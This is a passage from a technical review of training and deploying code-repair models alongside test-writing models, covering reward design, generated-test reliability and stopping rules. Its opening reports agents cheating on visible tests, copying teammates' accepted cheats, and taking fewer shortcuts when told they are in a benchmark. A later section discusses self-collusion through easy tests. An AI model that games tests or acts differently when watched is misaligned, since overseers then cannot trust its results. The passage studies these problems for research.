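Low scores may also depend on whether a model recognises a test. In one environment designed to tempt agents, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line to the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is still a good reason to make the four conditions look like ordinary repair requests.

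Earlier shortcuts can also influence later ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

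When a fixer works in several rounds, the program it receives may contain shortcuts it added in earlier rounds. The test set should therefore include programs that already contain a special case for an earlier hint, to find out whether the fixer removes it, leaves it or adds another.

The effect also carried over to new tasks. Vaid found that on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Each condition therefore needs its own conversation.

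### Training a more selective fixer

The best-supported remedy is to include correct programs in training. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 of them to 5,274 faulty ones. For the correct programs, the reward combined the test result with a penalty for each changed line, so returning the code unchanged earned the highest reward. They didn't mention in the prompt that the code might be correct.

| Model and training | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
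|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, faulty programs only | 55.1% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, with correct programs | 50.6% | 73.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, faulty programs only | 63.9% | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with correct programs | 61.3% | 71.8% | 7.9% |

Both models broke far fewer correct programs but also repaired fewer faulty ones, so the net effect depends on how many programs already work when they reach the fixer. The 4-billion-parameter model gains 9.9 points on correct programs and loses 4.5 on faulty ones, so it improves overall when more than about 31% of the programs are already correct. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 43%.

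Changing the prompt takes even less work. Zhan and colleagues asked models to check whether there was a bug and to return the code unchanged if there wasn't. With this prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on faulty programs left 51.4% of correct programs unchanged, up from 19.3%, and broke 10.9%, down from 17.8%. Every model they tried improved on both measures. A designer who uses such a prompt should check that the fixer doesn't start leaving real bugs in place.

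Including wrong hints in training is a natural next step, but the evidence for it is indirect. The trained ExecCritic fixer never saw wrong tests in training, and they hurt its performance almost as much as the untrained fixer's. Another version trained with generated tests, but its reward required it to pass them, so it doesn't show whether a fixer can learn to handle wrong hints. FixAudit's last stage is closer to the right design, but its published results don't separate the fixer's responses to right and wrong hints.

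Under a reward like FixAudit's, wrong hints are most useful for training when they accompany correct programs, because only then can following them lose the fixer the bonus. But if they appeared only with correct programs, the fixer could learn that a program is correct whenever a hint contradicts it. The fixer therefore also needs to train on faulty programs, some with right hints and some with wrong ones.

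Mixing in tasks without hints should keep the fixer able to work alone. Xia and colleagues' models received hints only after a whole group of attempts had failed, so they trained mostly without hints, and they improved on problems without them. No experiment described here varied the share of tasks without hints, so the right proportion has to be found by trial and error.

In systems with several rounds of repair, some direct evidence supports a bonus for solving the task on the first attempt. In ExecCritic, the bonus improved first attempts and raised the final score by 1.2 points. The bonus should depend on trusted tests, not on early agreement with the test writer.

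Any of these changes, taken too far, can produce a fixer that ignores good hints as well as bad ones. Repeating the four-condition test on the same programs at intervals during training would catch this, because the repair rate with valid hints would fall towards the rate with no hints.

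## Training the test writer to give more reliable hints

In ExecCritic, the fixer did worse with tests from an untrained test writer than with no tests. Training can make the test writer more accurate, but the reward has to come from trusted programs or trusted tests, because otherwise it would depend on the test writer's own guesses.

### Two rewards that go wrong

Rewarding the test writer whenever the current program fails its test would favour invented outputs. With lanterns at 8 and 9, the flawed program returns 1.0, so the test writer would be rewarded for the correct output, 8.0, but also for 4.0, 6.0 or any other number except 1.0. Making up a number is easier than working out the right one. *ATGen* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for test writers, includes a reward of this kind, given when the faulty program crashes or returns something other than the generated output. It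 balances this with a reward for accurate outputs.

Rewarding only valid tests has the opposite problem. A test writer can get the reward by choosing easy inputs, such as lanterns at 1 and 9, that the flawed program already handles correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried this while developing CURE, giving a reward of 1 for a test that every correct program passed and 0 otherwise. With this simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests and 14.7% of the invalid ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's own reward. If three-quarters of the tests were valid under both rewards, the signal factor J would be 0.40 with the simple reward and 0.45 with CURE's.

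A weighted average of the rewards for validity and for breaking programs works better than either reward alone. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them, and varied the weight on validity in the test writer's reward. Its score for test writers multiplies the share of correct tests by the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests caught. A 1.5-billion-parameter test writer scored 7.14 with equal weights. When validity had no weight, its training became unstable and it scored only 3.94. When only validity counted, the tests became trivial.

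Code-A1 replaces wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's before running the tests, so invented outputs never directly earn reward. Training still went worse when the test writer had no incentive to predict outputs correctly. In another run, the test writer produced only inputs, and the reference solution supplied all the outputs. The programming model did almost as well, but the share of correct tests fell to 11.2%, below the untrained model's 16.3%. That test writer would be of little use for hints after training, when there is no reference solution to supply the outputs.

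### Imitating good tests

Prasad and colleagues' recipe, UTGen, avoids rewards altogether and fine-tunes the model on examples of good tests. It builds each example from a programming problem with a reference solution:

1. A model alters the reference solution to introduce a bug.
2. The model writes several inputs, and the recipe keeps those on which the altered program and the reference solution give different results.
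3. The reference solution supplies the expected output for each remaining input.
4. The model writes an explanation of why that output is right, which goes before the output in the training example.

The test writer then learns to produce the input, explanation and output from the problem description and the faulty program. Every example is both valid and bug-revealing, so the training targets both properties, which Prasad and colleagues had found to trade off against each other. On their hardest dataset, the share of bug-revealing tests rose from 14.7% to 20.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 29.4% to 34.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

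The recipe's bugs are artificial, and the model explains answers it has already seen, which is easier than finding them. It also never learns from its own failed tests. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared UTGen with reinforcement learning on contest problems, using wrong programs that people had submitted. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter test writers on 437 of these programs. Its last column is the lower bound from the earlier audit, calculated from the paper's figures.

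| Training | Output accuracy | Attack rate | Both together | Contradictions that are right (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 22.9% | 11.0% | 15% |
| UTGen | 38.4% | 23.1% | 11.0% | 15% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 81.7% | 37.3% | 25.2% | 58% |
| ATGen | 82.2% | 38.4% | 25.9% | 59% |
| SCALF | 87.4% | 41.2% | 28.8% | 70% |

UTGen made no difference here, while ordinary GRPO more than doubled the share of bug-revealing tests. Its reward was one point for a correct output and one for an input that exposed the bug, with a penalty for a badly formatted test. To judge the input, Gan and colleagues compared the faulty program with the reference solution, not with the test's own expected output, so inventing an output couldn't earn that point. (SCALF is their own method, which a later part of this section describes.)

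All 437 programs had bugs. If some had been correct, the figures in the last column would be lower.

### Scoring a test by the programs it separates

For each problem in CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and software runs every program on every test. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. The reward for a generated test is then

- the number of wrong programs that fail it, if every correct program passes it;
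- minus the number of wrong programs that pass it, if any correct program fails it.

Let Bₗₖ be 1 if program l passes test k and 0 if it fails, and let W be the number of wrong programs. Both cases fit into one formula:

Rₖ = W × ∏(correct l) Bₗₖ − Σ(wrong l) Bₗₖ

The published formula takes the product over all programs, which would always make the first term zero. According to the accompanying explanation, the product should include only the correct programs.

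The reward comes from a theorem about choosing between a correct program and a wrong one by counting the tests each passes. Test k contributes Xₖ, which is +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the wrong one does, and 0 otherwise. Under the theorem's assumptions, the average of Xₖ, called μ, equals the signal factor J of a single generated test:

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b,

where p is again the chance that a test is valid, and a and b are the chances that a wrong program passes a valid test and an invalid one. Dividing CURE's reward by W gives an estimate of μ for a single test.

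By the theorem, the chance that the correct program passes more of m tests approaches 1 as m grows if and only if μ is positive. With μ = 0.2875, guaranteeing a 95% chance under the earlier bound, 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), requires at least 8 ln(20)/μ², or about 290 tests. This estimate is far too pessimistic, since a direct calculation with the earlier example's probabilities (p = 0.75, a = 0.6, b = 0.05) shows that ten tests are enough.

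Part of the difference comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to be from its average. The tightest version of the inequality would give 73 tests. The rest of the difference arises because the inequality also covers cases where tests often favour the wrong program, whereas here only 1.25% of them do. The bound is still a useful guide to how the number of tests scales, since halving μ quadruples the number it requires.

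The assumption that tests are independent is a more serious problem. Suppose the test writer misreads a quarter of the problems and gets every expected output wrong on those, but none on the rest. Overall, 75% of its tests are still valid and μ is still 0.2875. But on a misread problem the correct program fails every test, so it can never pass more tests than a wrong program. However many tests the model writes, the correct program wins on at most 75% of problems. Ten independent tests would have given 95%, so the bound is too high in this case.

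Gaps in the trusted tests also distort CURE's reward. If those tests miss the lantern bug, the flawed program is labeled correct. A generated test that exposes the bug then fails a program labeled correct, so the test's reward is zero or negative. This discourages the tests that would add most to the trusted ones. A correct reference solution avoids the problem because it gives the right output on any legal input.

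### Finding bugs in several repairs

Tang and colleagues use a reference solution in the third stage of FixAudit's training. The test writer reads the fixer's repaired program and writes one test. Its reward is

V × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × N),

where V is 1 if the expected output matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the test reveals a bug in the target program, and N is the number of other repairs in which it reveals a bug. The other repairs are the fixer's alternative attempts at the same problem.

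Most tests reveal no bug in the target, so a reward based on the target alone would often give a whole group of tests zero. Including other repairs gives tests more chances to earn a reward. But because N is a count rather than an average, a test that misses the target's bug and catches three other repairs earns 1.5, while one that catches only the target earns 0.5. The reward can therefore favour common mistakes over the target's bug. Even so, removing the other repairs lowered FixAudit's average Pass@1 from 34.66% to 32.34%, although the score on LiveCodeBench didn't change.

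Hiding the program from the test writer reduced performance more, lowering the average to 30.04%. The largest drop was on CodeContests, from 30.91% to 24.20%. Although there is evidence that faulty code misleads test writers, two parts of the training probably help this one use the code to choose an input without relying on it for the expected output. A test that copies the program's wrong output is invalid and gets no reward, and the first stage of training had already taught the model to derive outputs from the problem description alone.

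Code-A1 gave a similar result. When its test writer had no access to the program, the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter programming model fell from 56.95% to 55.00%.

### Rewards for tests in large codebases

For real software projects, Tao and colleagues train ExecCritic's test writer on bugs with known fixes. A test must fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. It can meet both conditions and still be a poor test, for example by demanding the exact wording of a warning or by checking only part of the bug. The researchers therefore also run each test on up to eight patches that the official tests have already labelled correct or wrong, and calculate

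balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail).

The two shares are 1 minus the false-negative rate and 1 minus the false-positive rate, so balanced accuracy, their average, equals (1 + J)/2. ExecCritic and CURE therefore grade a test by much the same quantity.

| Test | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Passes on the buggy code or fails on the fixed code | 0 |
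| Meets both conditions, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Meets both conditions, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Meets both conditions, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose three of the eight patches are correct and five are wrong. A test that accepts all three correct patches and rejects two of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.7 and earns 0.2. If it rejects four of the wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.9 and it earns 0.5. If all the patches are correct or all are wrong, the missing share counts as zero, so no test can earn more than 0.2. The reward is also halved if the test took more than eight steps longer than the quickest attempt in its group.

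Before reinforcement learning, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of a stronger DeepSeek model writing tests. On SWE-bench Verified, fine-tuning raised the share of tests that met both conditions from 22.2% to 39.6%, and 200 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The DeepSeek model reached 73.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.8%, so designers who can afford a good off-the-shelf model may be better off using it than training a small one.

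Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both seem necessary. Doubling the fine-tuning examples to 10,000 brought no further gain, but when reinforcement learning started from the untrained model, the reward stayed low and erratic. Tao and colleagues say this happened because the untrained model often produced invalid tests or whole groups with zero reward, which left little to learn from.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. Fine-tuning on tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol, without its reasoning, gave 35.4%, and reinforcement learning then added less than a point. The DeepSeek examples were a better starting point, possibly because they included the reasoning, but the two sets also came from different models.

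The test writer trained only on Python projects. Its success rate was 66.7% on Rust, 58.3% on C++, 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java. Tao and colleagues don't give the untrained model's scores for these languages, so it's unclear whether training helped with any of them. A high success rate in one language doesn't guarantee a high rate in another, so the test writer needs a separate audit for each.

### Wrong alarms on correct programs

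The lantern example shows how the rewards differ. Of the eight repairs in the group from the beginning, two are correct, one uses half the first distance and five leave the bug in place. For FixAudit, one of those five is the target and the other seven repairs form the extra pool. For ExecCritic, the original flawed program is the buggy code and the eight repairs are the labelled patches.

| Test | Paid for failing the program | Paid for validity | CURE | FixAudit | ExecCritic |
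|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanterns at 8 and 9, expects 8.0 (right) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Lanterns at 1 and 9, expects 4.0 (right, but easy) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lanterns at 8 and 9, expects 4.0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lanterns at 8 and 9, expects 1.0 (wrong, repeats the bug) | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lanterns at 8 and 9, expects 6.0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CURE, FixAudit and ExecCritic all give the highest reward to the test that would be most useful to a fixer. But FixAudit and ExecCritic give zero to both an easy valid test and a wrong one, and CURE gives the easy test the same reward as the test with the wrong output 6.0.

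This matters most when the program is already correct. No valid test can reveal a bug in it, so under FixAudit's reward the test writer gets nothing for the target whether the test's expected output is right or wrong. If the other repairs are correct too, the reward does not discourage false alarms. CURE likewise gives every test zero when all 16 programs are correct. Yet wrong hints are most dangerous in this case, because the fixer may break a working program.

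A small reward for any valid test, say 0.1, would encourage the test writer to be accurate when it can't find a bug. Code-A1 and ordinary GRPO in Gan and colleagues' comparison both reward validity separately. This reward must stay well below the one for revealing a bug, or the test writer will go back to writing trivial tests.

As the fixer improves, there are fewer wrong programs for the test writer to train on. ATGen addresses this by having a second model search for programs that pass the current generated tests but fail a trusted suite. The test writer then trains on bugs that its tests missed.

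### When the input is good but the output is wrong

A test with lanterns at 8 and 9 and an expected output of 4.0 would be a good test if that output were corrected, but FixAudit gives it no reward. Gan and colleagues' method, SCALF, gets the correct output from the reference solution and shows it to a copy of the test writer. It then trains the original test writer, which doesn't see that output, to bring the probabilities it assigns to each word of its own answer closer to the copy's. For all other tests, SCALF uses a version of GRPO in which a separate model also scores each step of the reasoning. Those step scores count only when the finished test is valid and bug-revealing, so a bad test can't get extra reward for plausible reasoning.

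Adding only the correction to ordinary GRPO raised the share of bug-revealing tests from 25.2% to 28.4% on the 437 programs. Where GRPO had found a good input but predicted the wrong output, adding the correction led to full success in 30.2% of cases and lost the good input in 13.2%. The complete method reached 28.8%. Its 13-test lead over ATGen could be chance, but it also led on a second set of 3,341 programs, by 11.4% to 9.2%.

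SCALF's remaining errors are encouraging for a hint-based design. Its figures imply that 55 of the 437 tests had a wrong expected output, but that 54 of those used an input on which the program was also wrong. So when a test contradicted the program, the program almost always had a bug, even if the expected output was wrong, and a fixer that used only the input would rarely have been misled.

This didn't hold on the larger set, where the tests were less accurate. Even on the most favourable assumption, the program was wrong on only about 55% of the inputs where a SCALF test contradicted it. An audit should therefore report how often a contradiction points to a real bug, as well as how often the tests' expected outputs are right.

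### One model or two

CURE and FixAudit train one model to write both programs and tests, while ExecCritic and Code-A1 train a separate model for each. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue for separate models because a single model could collude with itself. If it is given its own program, it can write easy tests that the program passes, and the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak tests.

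That danger arises only if generated tests affect the program's reward. In CURE and in FixAudit's last stage, only trusted tests determine it, so an easy generated test can't raise the fixer's reward.

The measured benefit of two models is also small. The table gives Code-A1's average scores on three programming benchmarks.

| Model size | One model for both roles | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.88% | 56.95% |
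| 3B | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 70.39% | 70.72% |

To prevent collusion, the single model wrote tests without seeing the program. When the 1.5-billion-parameter pair couldn't see the program either, it scored 55.00%, less than the single model. The pair's advantage therefore seems to come from reading the code, which FixAudit's single model can also do.

Tao and colleagues would prefer a single model in principle, because it would be simpler to deploy and skills might carry over between the roles. They trained two models because the roles have different actions and rewards, and because joint training might lead the roles to adapt to each other instead of to the task.

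Even when the test writer and the fixer are trained separately, they can misread a bug report in the same way. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their two agents, which both started from the same Qwen model. Trusted programs expose such mistakes during training, but afterwards the fixer gets no warning of them.

A designer can check whether the test writer and the fixer misread problems in the same way. The test writer generates tests from the problem description alone, and the designer runs the invalid ones on wrong programs written by the fixer and by an unrelated model. If the fixer's programs pass clearly more of these tests, the fixer and test writer probably share misreadings. A test writer from another model family may then be worth trying, even if it is no more accurate overall.

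## Using generated tests once training is over

In the last stage of FixAudit's training, a wrong generated test could mislead the fixer but couldn't raise its reward, which was based on hidden tests. After training there are no hidden tests. A system that repairs a new program still has to guide each repair, decide when to stop and choose which program to submit, often with only a few public tests and whatever tests the model writes.

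Once training is over, a test that was only a hint is therefore used to judge programs. In training, a fixer gained nothing by using half the first distance to match the lantern test's wrong output of 4.0. But after training, the same repair makes the test pass, and the system may then stop and submit the program.

### Early systems

In *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote tests for its own program. When a test failed, the model described in words what had gone wrong and tried again. With GPT-4, this raised the share of problems solved from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to wrong programs that passed the model's own tests, which ended the repair too early. Such programs made up 16.3% of those that passed on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

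*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds that Reflexion evaluated programs with hidden tests before repairing them. Reflexion's gains therefore don't show what a model can achieve with its own tests alone.

AlphaCodium (Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman, 2024) first repairs a program against the public tests and treats the ones the program passes as trusted "anchors". It then takes the generated tests one at a time. If the program passes a test, that test becomes another anchor. If it fails, the model tries to repair the program, but the repaired version must still pass every anchor.

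Anchors protect only the behaviour they cover. In the public tests for the lantern problem, the first lantern is never far from the start of the street, so these tests wouldn't block a repair that uses half the distance. A generated test that repeats the program's mistake can also become an anchor. If the flawed lantern program passes a test that wrongly expects 1.0, and that test becomes an anchor, the system will reject the correct repair.

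### Guiding the repair

Prasad and colleagues designed a repair procedure, UTDebug, on the assumption that some generated tests are wrong:

1. The test writer reads the problem description and the current program, and proposes an input.
2. The model predicts the expected output for that input eight times. The most common answer becomes the expected output if it gets at least four votes. Otherwise, the system discards the input.
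3. The system repeats these steps until it has enough tests, usually three.
4. It runs the program on all of them and returns the program unchanged if none fails.
5. If a test fails, the fixer sees that one test and edits the program.
6. The system keeps the edit only if the new program passes more of the generated tests than the old one did. Otherwise, it goes back to the old program.

It repeats this for up to three rounds. The table shows how many of 325 faulty MBPP programs a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model repaired with different parts of the procedure.

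| Procedure | Tests written from the description only | Tests from a trained test writer |
|---|---|---|
| Full UTDebug | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Without voting on outputs | 30.8% | 26.2% |
| Without going back after a bad edit | 32.6% | 34.4% |

The model repaired 23.1% when it had only its own criticism of the program and no tests, so without voting, the trained test writer's tests were only slightly better than none. Voting mattered more for these tests because the trained writer produces inputs meant to expose bugs, and the correct outputs for such inputs are harder to predict. Voting can't correct a misreading that most of the eight predictions share.

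Undoing bad edits let UTDebug fix about ten more programs. But every program in this experiment was faulty, so the results don't show how the rule affects correct ones. A correct program already passes every valid test, so an edited version can pass more tests only by passing an invalid one. If each input has a single right answer, a program that passes an invalid test is wrong, so any edit UTDebug accepts to a correct program breaks it.

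Suppose the lantern program is already correct and the street has length 10. Two of the three tests are valid, with lanterns at 1 and 9 (expected output 4.0) and at 2 and 8 (expected output 3.0). The third has lanterns at 8 and 9 and wrongly expects 4.0. The correct program passes two tests, but a program that halves the distance to the first lantern passes all three, so UTDebug accepts it. If the second valid test instead had lanterns at 6 and 9 and expected 6.0, the half-distance program would return 3.0 and fail it. Both programs would then pass two tests, and UTDebug would keep the correct one. This protection depends on a valid test covering the same behaviour as the wrong test.

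Designers also have to choose how much of a failed test to show the model repairing the program. Chen and colleagues compared telling the model only that its program was wrong with also showing it the input, the expected output and the program's own output. Each model wrote ten tests per problem and had up to two rounds of repair. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests for scoring.

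| Model | No repair | Trusted tests, pass or fail only | Trusted tests, details | Own tests, pass or fail only | Own tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 81.7% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |

Showing models the details of a failed test, rather than only that it failed, helped all four models when the tests were trusted and hurt all four when the models had written the tests themselves. In one case, GPT-4o rewrote a correct condition in a correct program to fit a test that expected 1 instead of 4, a wrong value it would not have seen if told only that the test failed.

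On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, pass-or-fail feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 46.0% to 49.1%, and detailed feedback raised it to 48.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% with pass-or-fail feedback but fell to 49.3% with detailed feedback. The two smaller models scored lower with both kinds of feedback. Detailed feedback did better than pass-or-fail feedback in a few of the MBPP results.

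Chen and colleagues also tried showing the model only the test's input and the values of the program's variables as it ran, with no expected output and no verdict. All four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench, and three improved on HumanEval+. This is the most cautious way to use a generated test, because the model repairing the program never sees the expected output, which is the part most likely to be wrong. But the gains were much smaller than those from trusted tests on HumanEval+.

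These models are from 2024. Stronger models write better tests, so details may now help more often.

### Deciding when to stop

Most of these systems stop repairing a program when it passes the generated tests. As a result, a wrong test can keep the repair going after the program is correct, and weak tests can end it while a bug remains.

Chen and colleagues' figures show how easily a correct program can fail generated tests. On HumanEval and MBPP, 77 to 90% of the models' expected outputs were right, but only 44 to 59% of the ten-test suites had no errors. The errors clustered on certain problems. If GPT-4o's errors had been spread evenly over HumanEval, about 34% of its suites would have had none, instead of 59%.

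GPT-4o generated 67 HumanEval test suites with at least one wrong expected output, but only 20 of its 164 programs were wrong on HumanEval+. So at least 47 correct programs were tested with a suite that no correct program could pass. Even if all 20 wrong programs also failed their tests, at least 70% of the programs that failed were correct. Chen and colleagues also found that most programs that failed on HumanEval and MBPP were correct. On LiveCodeBench, where more programs were wrong, a program that failed was more likely to be wrong.

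When the number of tests per problem rose from 10 to 20, the share of fully correct HumanEval suites fell from 59% to 48%, and repair with detailed feedback did slightly worse.

Tests that miss the bug can also be worse than no tests. Prasad and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model debug their 170 programs with subtle bugs. It repaired 32.9% of them with no tests, 22.9% with tests written from the description alone and 45.3% with tests from the trained test writer. False passes probably caused the drop to 22.9%, since UTDebug returns a program as soon as no test fails, and description-only tests rarely found these bugs.

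In ExecCritic, a pass ends the repair at once, but the fixer can overrule a failure. Tao and colleagues tell the fixer in its prompt to treat the result as "environment feedback, not an absolute veto". They don't report how often fixers overrule a test, so it's unclear how much this freedom helps.

The bigger risk may be that a repair passes the generated test but leaves other required behaviour broken, because a pass ends the process and nobody can overrule it. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, generated tests raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, about half the gain from official tests, which raised it to 89.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, generated tests raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of what a Pro task requires. An average Pro task has about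 14 official tests that fail because of the original bug, compared with three on Verified.

If the program still fails after five revisions, ExecCritic submits the latest version. The first attempt is probably a better choice. If the test is right, every version that failed it is wrong, so it doesn't matter which one the system submits. If the test is wrong, the first attempt is the only version written before the test could influence it. The latest version is better when the revisions happen to fix some other bug.

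*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs the process for much longer. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a program and tests for it, sees the results, then writes new versions of both. Training allowed three such turns, but the model could take 25 in use. On LiveCodeBench problems from 2025, it solved 34.8% on the first turn and 38.7% by turn 25. With a limit of eight turns, it reached 37.7%, so the last 17 turns added only one point.

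With more revision turns, a wrong test has more chances to make the model break a correct program. Jin and colleagues report, however, that revision broke none of ReVeal's correct programs on LiveCodeBench or CodeContests. When they trained the model only on the quality of the final program, revision over eight turns broke 1.3% of correct programs on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests.

The difference probably comes from the tests. Full ReVeal training rewards a set of tests for the share that a known correct solution passes, and for any improvement in the next program. The first reward encourages accurate tests, and the second keeps the model from writing only trivial ones. A long run on self-written tests therefore seems workable when the model has learned to write good ones, but copying the 25 turns without that training wouldn't be safe.

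### Choosing the program to submit

A system can use generated tests to choose among several programs it has produced. A wrong test does less damage here than in a stopping rule, because it is one vote among many. CURE's theorem shows that, with enough tests, the vote will favour the correct program if the tests' errors are independent and J is positive.

Prasad and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write ten programs per problem and three tests per program, then submitted the program that passed the most of the pooled tests. On HumanEval+, a single program was correct 81.6% of the time. Choosing among the ten with a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to score answers gave 83.5%, and choosing with tests from the trained test writer gave 88.0%. Tests from the untrained model also beat the scoring model, scoring 85.4% or 85.7% depending on the prompt.

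FixAudit runs up to five cycles of testing and repair, each producing two candidate programs. Tang and colleagues first discard every candidate that fails a public test. If several remain, they submit the one that passes the most valid generated tests. This step added 2.4 points to average Pass@1, or about 20 of the 877 problems. The largest gain was on CodeContests, from 25.9% to 30.9%. The versions with and without this step used the same trained model, so differences between training runs can't explain the gain, although random variation in the generated programs might explain some of it.

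Tang and colleagues don't explain how FixAudit recognises a valid test at this point. Without a reference solution, it could only estimate validity. If they used reference solutions, the gain would be larger than a real user could expect.

Putting the public tests first is sensible, since no number of generated votes can then outweigh a trusted result. But the generated tests' votes aren't independent of the candidates, because the fixer revised some of those programs after seeing the same tests. If it followed a wrong test, the revised program passes that test and gains a vote over the correct program. In the lantern problem, the fixer could use half the distance because a test expects 4.0, and the same test would then count in favor of the resulting program.

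The tests in Prasad and colleagues' experiment didn't have this problem, because the model never revised the ten programs to fit them. A repair system can avoid it too by writing a fresh set of tests for the final choice and never showing them to the fixer. These tests should come from the problem description alone, or at least from more than one candidate, so that they don't all follow one program's logic. Even then, they may reflect the same misreading of the problem that produced the wrong hint.

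It also makes sense to keep the first attempt among the candidates, since storing every version takes almost no space. UTDebug and ExecCritic each carry forward one current program, so one bad edit can erase a correct early version.

### Training for the decisions made in use

Current systems train their fixers with more reliable tests than the fixers get in use. During training, ReVeal ran a generated test only if a known correct solution confirmed its expected output, but in use it runs every generated test. ExecCritic's main fixer was also given only trusted tests in training. ReVeal's results suggest that this difference does little harm when the tests are accurate, but poor tests lowered ExecCritic's score.

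FixAudit's last stage exposes the fixer to tests that may be wrong, but only trains it to make a single repair. The fixer never learns whether to stop, and its reward doesn't depend on which candidate the system would have chosen. Tang and colleagues leave a stopping rule to future work.

Training would match real use more closely if each episode ran exactly as the deployed system will. The fixer would see unfiltered generated tests, the usual rules would determine when repair stops and which program is submitted, and hidden tests would score only that program. Stopping after a false pass or following a wrong test would then reduce the fixer's reward. None of these systems trains in quite this way. ExecCritic's version with generated tests comes close, but it gave almost no reward to a correct program that failed the generated test.

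A designer can measure the rules without retraining anything, using problems that have trusted tests and that the fixer hasn't trained on. The designer hides the trusted test results from the system and uses them only to count how often it stops on a wrong program, keeps changing a correct one, or discards a correct candidate at the end. The sample needs the usual mix of correct and faulty first attempts.

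These counts can help set how much evidence the system should require before it changes a program. On APPS, perhaps only 35% of the tests that contradicted the fixer's program were right. At that rate, one failed test is enough reason to look for a bug, but not to replace a program that passes every public test. The system could require a second test on a different input, with its expected output predicted separately, before it accepts the change.

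If a programmer is available, the system can ask for the correct output on an input where the first attempt and the revised program give different results. For the lantern problem, it could ask for the smallest radius on a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9. Working out one answer by hand takes much less effort than writing a whole test suite, and it gives the system a trusted test where its candidates disagree.
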